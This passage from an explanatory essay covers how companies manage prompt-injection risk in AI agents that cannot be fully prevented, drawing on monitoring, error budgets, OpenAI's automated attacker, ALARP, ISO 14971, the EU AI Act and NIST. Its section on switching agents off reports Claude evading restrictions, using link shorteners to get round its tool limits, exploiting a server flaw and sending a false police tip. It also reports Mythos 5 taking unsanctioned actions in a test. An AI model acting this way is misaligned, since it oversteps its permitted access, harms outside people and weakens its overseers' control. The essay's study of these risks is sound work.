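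Real counts vary more than this, because mail volume changes with the day of the week and one hostile newsletter can trigger refusals in a thousand inboxes. The company should compare each day with the same weekday in other weeks, and count distinct texts as well as events. An alarm may also have a harmless cause, such as a software update that made the agent request a folder under its old name.

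The response can be automatic if waiting for a person would take too long. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity by a model, and to pause the activity if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's similar tool blocks a suspected attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The difference in timing could matter for an email agent that reads a million items a day, because it would read about 20,800 more in 30 minutes.

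Pausing the agent may not cut off its access, because a credential it has already passed to another service may keep working. OpenAI's guide therefore treats stopping a task and revoking access as separate steps, and advises companies to practise both before giving agents broad autonomy.

### Error budgets

Engineers who run online services often set an error budget, the amount of failure they will allow over a period. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. Once the budget is used up, the team puts off risky changes and works on reliability.

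The company could give its email agent a budget of 24 harmful actions a year, or six a quarter. If the agent took nine or more in one quarter, the company would postpone any plan to let it make payments. Some postponements would be due to bad luck, since an agent with a true average of six a quarter has a 15% chance of taking at least nine.

Error budgets suit failures that are roughly interchangeable, such as minutes of downtime. Hijackings differ too much for a single total. An unwanted meeting invitation and a leaked medical file should not count equally, so the company would need separate budgets by severity and would allow no failures in the most severe category. Attackers can also use up the whole budget in a day. In addition, the count includes only the failures that someone finds. If the company discovers a third of the harmful actions, nine recorded in three months would mean that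 about 27 occurred. A team could therefore appear to stay within its budget by investigating less.

### OpenAI's response loop

Monitoring catches attacks that have already reached users. OpenAI also tries to find attacks before they do, using the automated attacker that tests them on its browser agent. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can reproduce it and follow the same process.

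OpenAI reports that the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. By December 2025, OpenAI had responded to one such discovery by giving all Atlas users a newly trained agent. This is good evidence that the loop finds real weaknesses and that OpenAI acts on them. OpenAI says the results show early promise and expects them to reduce real-world risk, but it gives no figures for hijackings or losses among users before and after an update.

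Anthropic reported that new safeguards in its Chrome extension cut the success rate of its own attacker against Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%. This before-and-after comparison is closer to what one would want, but it still measures attacks in a test. Harm to users also depends on how many attackers there are, which tasks people give the agent and how much access it has. If people connect their bank accounts because the agent is safer, total losses could rise while the attack success rate falls.

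A company could separate the effect of an update from changes in the number of attackers by giving the update to a randomly chosen half of its users. Suppose an update to the email agent halves the number of successful attacks. After three months, the company would expect about 23 among users with the old version and 11 among users with the new one. Random variation alone could plausibly produce that difference, and the company would have only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. After a year, the expected numbers would be 91 and 46, which would be fairly convincing. A provider with millions of users could get an answer sooner, but would have to leave half of them with the weaker version in the meantime.

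### Switching the agent off

The remaining option is withdrawal. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic cut internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. The decision applied to internal tests and did not take the company's products off the market.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits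 a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

Monitoring had contributed little in one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic 81 days later. It had never reached them through the website, where it was marked as spam.

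The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 this access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs.

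Disconnecting a test from the internet removes the exposure if the disconnection is real. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Disconnection therefore needs a technical barrier and someone to check it. Disconnection also makes tests less realistic. A model working on copies of websites may meet fewer of the obstacles that led Claude to misbehave, so the developer could learn less about what it will do for customers who connect it to the internet.

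The condition for restoring access is harder to set. If a company waits for a guarantee and the failure turns out to be permanent, the suspension will never end. OpenAI recommends that companies write down in advance what an agent needs before it can resume work. For the email agent, this might be a new permission system and 3,000 trials without a failure against the kind of attack that caused the suspension.

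David C says that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. This can be true of one department even if the agent is worth using in the rest of the company. If the agent saves each of the 4,000 employees ten minutes on 250 working days a year, and an hour is worth $40, the benefit is about $6.7 million a year, well above the expected loss of $1.8 million. The 40 people who run payroll account for about $67,000 of that benefit. They receive 1% of the mail, so the company should expect about 1.8 hijackings a year among them. If each would cost $200,000, the expected loss in payroll alone is about $365,000 a year, more than five times the benefit, and the company should switch the agent off there. It should also give those employees a safe alternative, because OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people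 towards less supervised tools.

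## Who decides what residual rate is acceptable?

The company that switched off its email agent only in payroll believed that some attacks would always get through in every department. It treated payroll differently because a successful attack there would cost more. Proofs, tests and failed repairs can help answer the factual question of whether a failure will persist, but the decision to tolerate it also depends on what the system is worth and who would be harmed.

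The fact that a failure cannot be fixed is not enough to justify accepting it. A company may refuse to run a system because of a failure that nobody can fix, even a rare one. It may also tolerate a failure it could fix, such as a chatbot's clumsy phrasing, because the fix would cost too much. Industries that have long worked with dangerous machinery and imperfect medical devices have procedures for deciding which failures to accept.

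### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its explanation of the test on a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate if it saved five employees from bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

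The test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a safeguard costs £300,000 a year and prevents harm worth £200,000. An ordinary analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the company would probably have to adopt it, because a ratio of 1.5 to 1 is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the safeguard cost £20 million, a ratio of 100 to 1, the company could probably refuse. HSE gives no fixed ratio, and accepts a greater disproportion when the risk is larger. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the company should also subtract any savings from the cost. If the £300,000 safeguard saved £120,000 in other expenses, the company would compare £180,000 with £200,000, and an ordinary analysis would also favour the safeguard.

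Inspectors seldom need such calculations, because they can usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have none, and inspectors then weigh the risk against the cost. HSE also tells its staff not to enforce a high standard just because a few employers have adopted it. By the same reasoning, one AI company's unusually strong safeguard would not immediately oblige its competitors to match it.

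Britain's Health and Safety Executive accepts that people will sometimes come to harm even when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and says that only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely. An ALARP decision does not depend on whether the risk is permanent. Even if no complete cure exists, the employer still has to consider every partial measure. The employer should review new controls from time to time, and evidence that a risk is larger or smaller than people thought can change what the law requires. Health and safety law does not cover most leaked emails, so for many AI failures ALARP is only a model that a company or legislator could copy.

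### The steps for medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. Under ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current third edition, the manufacturer works through roughly these steps:

1. Write down the criteria for an acceptable risk.
2. Identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be.
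3. Reduce the risks and evaluate what remains, weighing it against the device's benefits where necessary.
4. Check whether the safety measures have created new risks.
5. Evaluate all the remaining risks together.
6. Tell users about the significant ones, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, explains that the fifth step is necessary because several small risks can add up to an unexpectedly large one. If a device has 20 independent risks and each harms one patient in 1,000, about one patient in 50 will suffer at least one harm. If the total is unacceptable, the manufacturer can add safety measures, change the device or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of these is enough, the manufacturer must abandon the device. The company that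 removed its email agent from payroll similarly restricted the agent's intended use.

The standard requires objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. The manufacturer decides whether a device is safe enough to sell, and a doctor and patient then decide whether to use it in a particular procedure. They need to know the remaining risks, which for radiotherapy can include reddened skin. An employee whose company installs an email agent may have less choice, and a customer whose message the agent leaks has none. ISO notes that people judge a risk partly by whether their exposure to it seems involuntary, so employees and customers might reasonably want a lower failure rate than the company that chose the agent.

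### What AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include programs that sort job applications and so probably David C's example of a language model that scores CVs. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, requires a provider (the organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it) to reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand, so it can't measure a failure rate of 3% and then announce that 3% was the limit.

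Article 9 doesn't set a number or specify who judges what is acceptable. A draft European standard written to support the Act, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), assigns that judgment to the provider. Like ISO 14971, it requires objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The draft can still change, and its German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November.

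Prompt injection should not fall outside Article 9 even if it has no cure. Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, which could tempt a provider to call a failure permanent and claim an exemption. But this scope includes risks that a provider can only mitigate, and a developer can mitigate prompt injection by limiting what a hijacked agent is able to do. Article 9(5) also calls for control measures for risks "that cannot be eliminated".

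*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets the rule through ALARP. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, and should not deploy a system whose risk is still unacceptable after that. The wording of the two standards differs, since Article 9(5) asks for risks to be reduced "in as far as technically feasible", whereas the Court of Appeal described "reasonably practicable" as narrower than "physically possible". Teichmann also points out that the Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Deciding how much bias in a CV-scoring program is acceptable takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

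These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework, which it is revising. The current text, *Framing Risk* (2023), does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. It tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no law or industry guideline sets one. It warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, since "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated", and can divert resources from more serious risks. But it also says that development and deployment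 should stop safely when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until someone can manage those risks sufficiently.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), NIST's newer draft on attacks, describes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks on AI systems, so it accounts for attacks that succeed. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge to give later standards a common vocabulary. A company could use these categories to specify which attackers its tolerated failure rate applies to.

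### Who answers for the failures that remain?

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in language models that The Decoder says is OpenAI's job to fix. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

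The Decoder is right that users did not create the weakness and can't repair it. But if no complete repair exists, demanding one from OpenAI doesn't settle who should do what in the meantime. OpenAI can still restrict the agent, disclose its failure rate and compensate people for losses. Although OpenAI compares the problem to scams, it has put considerable work into defences and has not left the problem to users. Its advice to users is easier to criticise. OpenAI asks them to check confirmation requests carefully, but people who see many harmless requests tend to approve them by habit. If the agent's safety depends on that check, some of the burden has moved to the user.

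Amer and colleagues, who proved that some policies have no exact guard, warn against using their theorem as an excuse. They call a general promise of perfect safeguards "an ethical failure of precision", and call it a moral failure to use either that promise or its impossibility to avoid responsibility. They want anyone who proposes a system or a restriction to answer three questions:

- **What, precisely, is being assured?** The answer should separate what someone has proved from what they have measured and what they only expect.
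- **What might the restriction cost?** Blocking an output can cause harm too, for instance if a guard on an email agent withholds a genuine security warning.
- **Who can question and repair the system?** These people need enough information, time and authority to change the policy or suspend the system.

The company might have promised that its email agent will never disclose confidential information. If no guard can enforce that rule exactly by reading messages, Amer and colleagues would have the company state the error rate it tolerates, the conditions of use and the attacker it has in mind. For example, it could promise at most one disclosure per 100,000 outgoing messages, against outsiders who can each send up to ten hostile emails, and name the person who reviews every disclosure. Employees and customers could then object to the number or check whether the company is meeting it.

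The third question also bears on human approval. Amer and colleagues argue that an approval step alone is not responsible oversight. An employee who must approve 50 messages a day and cannot suspend the agent may be blamed for a failure they could do little to prevent. The three questions don't determine an acceptable rate, but they make it harder to set one without making someone accountable for it.

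A deployer can also refuse the risk, as David C of the NCSC suggests for systems that can't tolerate it. He tells buyers to beware of suppliers who claim their products "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer those who understand how their products reduce it. In December 2025 the research company Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers for the time being. An organisation can follow that advice without deciding whether prompt injection is permanent, and can lift the block if the browsers become safe enough.

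### Compared with what?

People often judge an AI system's failure rate against human error, as OpenAI does when it holds its agent to the standard of a competent colleague. NIST agrees that a system meant to replace or assist people needs a baseline for comparison, but warns that one is hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. An AI system can also do more damage than people with the same error rate, because every copy of an agent may fall for the same scam email.

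A single person may also be the wrong comparison, because organisations often have people check each other's work. Suppose a clerk misses 2% of fraudulent invoices and a second clerk misses a tenth of those, so together they miss 0.2%. A model that misses 0.5% misses a quarter as many as the first clerk, but replacing both clerks with it would let through two and a half times as many fraudulent invoices. An organisation should compare the model with the whole process it would replace.

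A system with a lower failure rate than the process it replaces can still cause more harm in total if it is so cheap and convenient that people use it much more. Suppose a company's staff answer 100,000 customer questions a year and give harmful advice in 1% of their answers. The company replaces them with a chatbot that gives harmful advice in 0.25% of its answers, and customers start asking more questions. If they ask more than 400,000 a year, the chatbot will give more harmful answers in total than the staff did.

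| Who answers | Questions a year | Harmful answers | Total harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Chatbot, same demand | 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 |
| Chatbot, higher demand | 2,000,000 | 0.25% | 5,000 |

The number of harmful answers is five times as high as before, even though each answer is only a quarter as likely to be harmful. Total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. If the average harm stays the same, a fourfold fall in the failure rate reduces total harm only if use grows less than fourfold, which here means to fewer than 400,000 questions.

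Whether the higher total makes the chatbot a mistake depends on what customers would otherwise have done about the extra 1.9 million questions. If they would have guessed the answers and harmed themselves 3% of the time, the old arrangement caused 57,000 harmful errors that the company never counted, plus the staff's 1,000. The chatbot then cuts the total from 58,000 to 5,000. If the questions were idle and leaving them unanswered would have caused no harm, the chatbot adds 4,000 harmful answers, and the company has to decide whether its benefits justify them.

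A limit on total harm also needs someone who can see the total. If 1,000 companies use the same model and each accepts five serious errors a year, together they accept 5,000, but no company has had to consider that number. The model's developer or a regulator could, but only if the companies report their errors.
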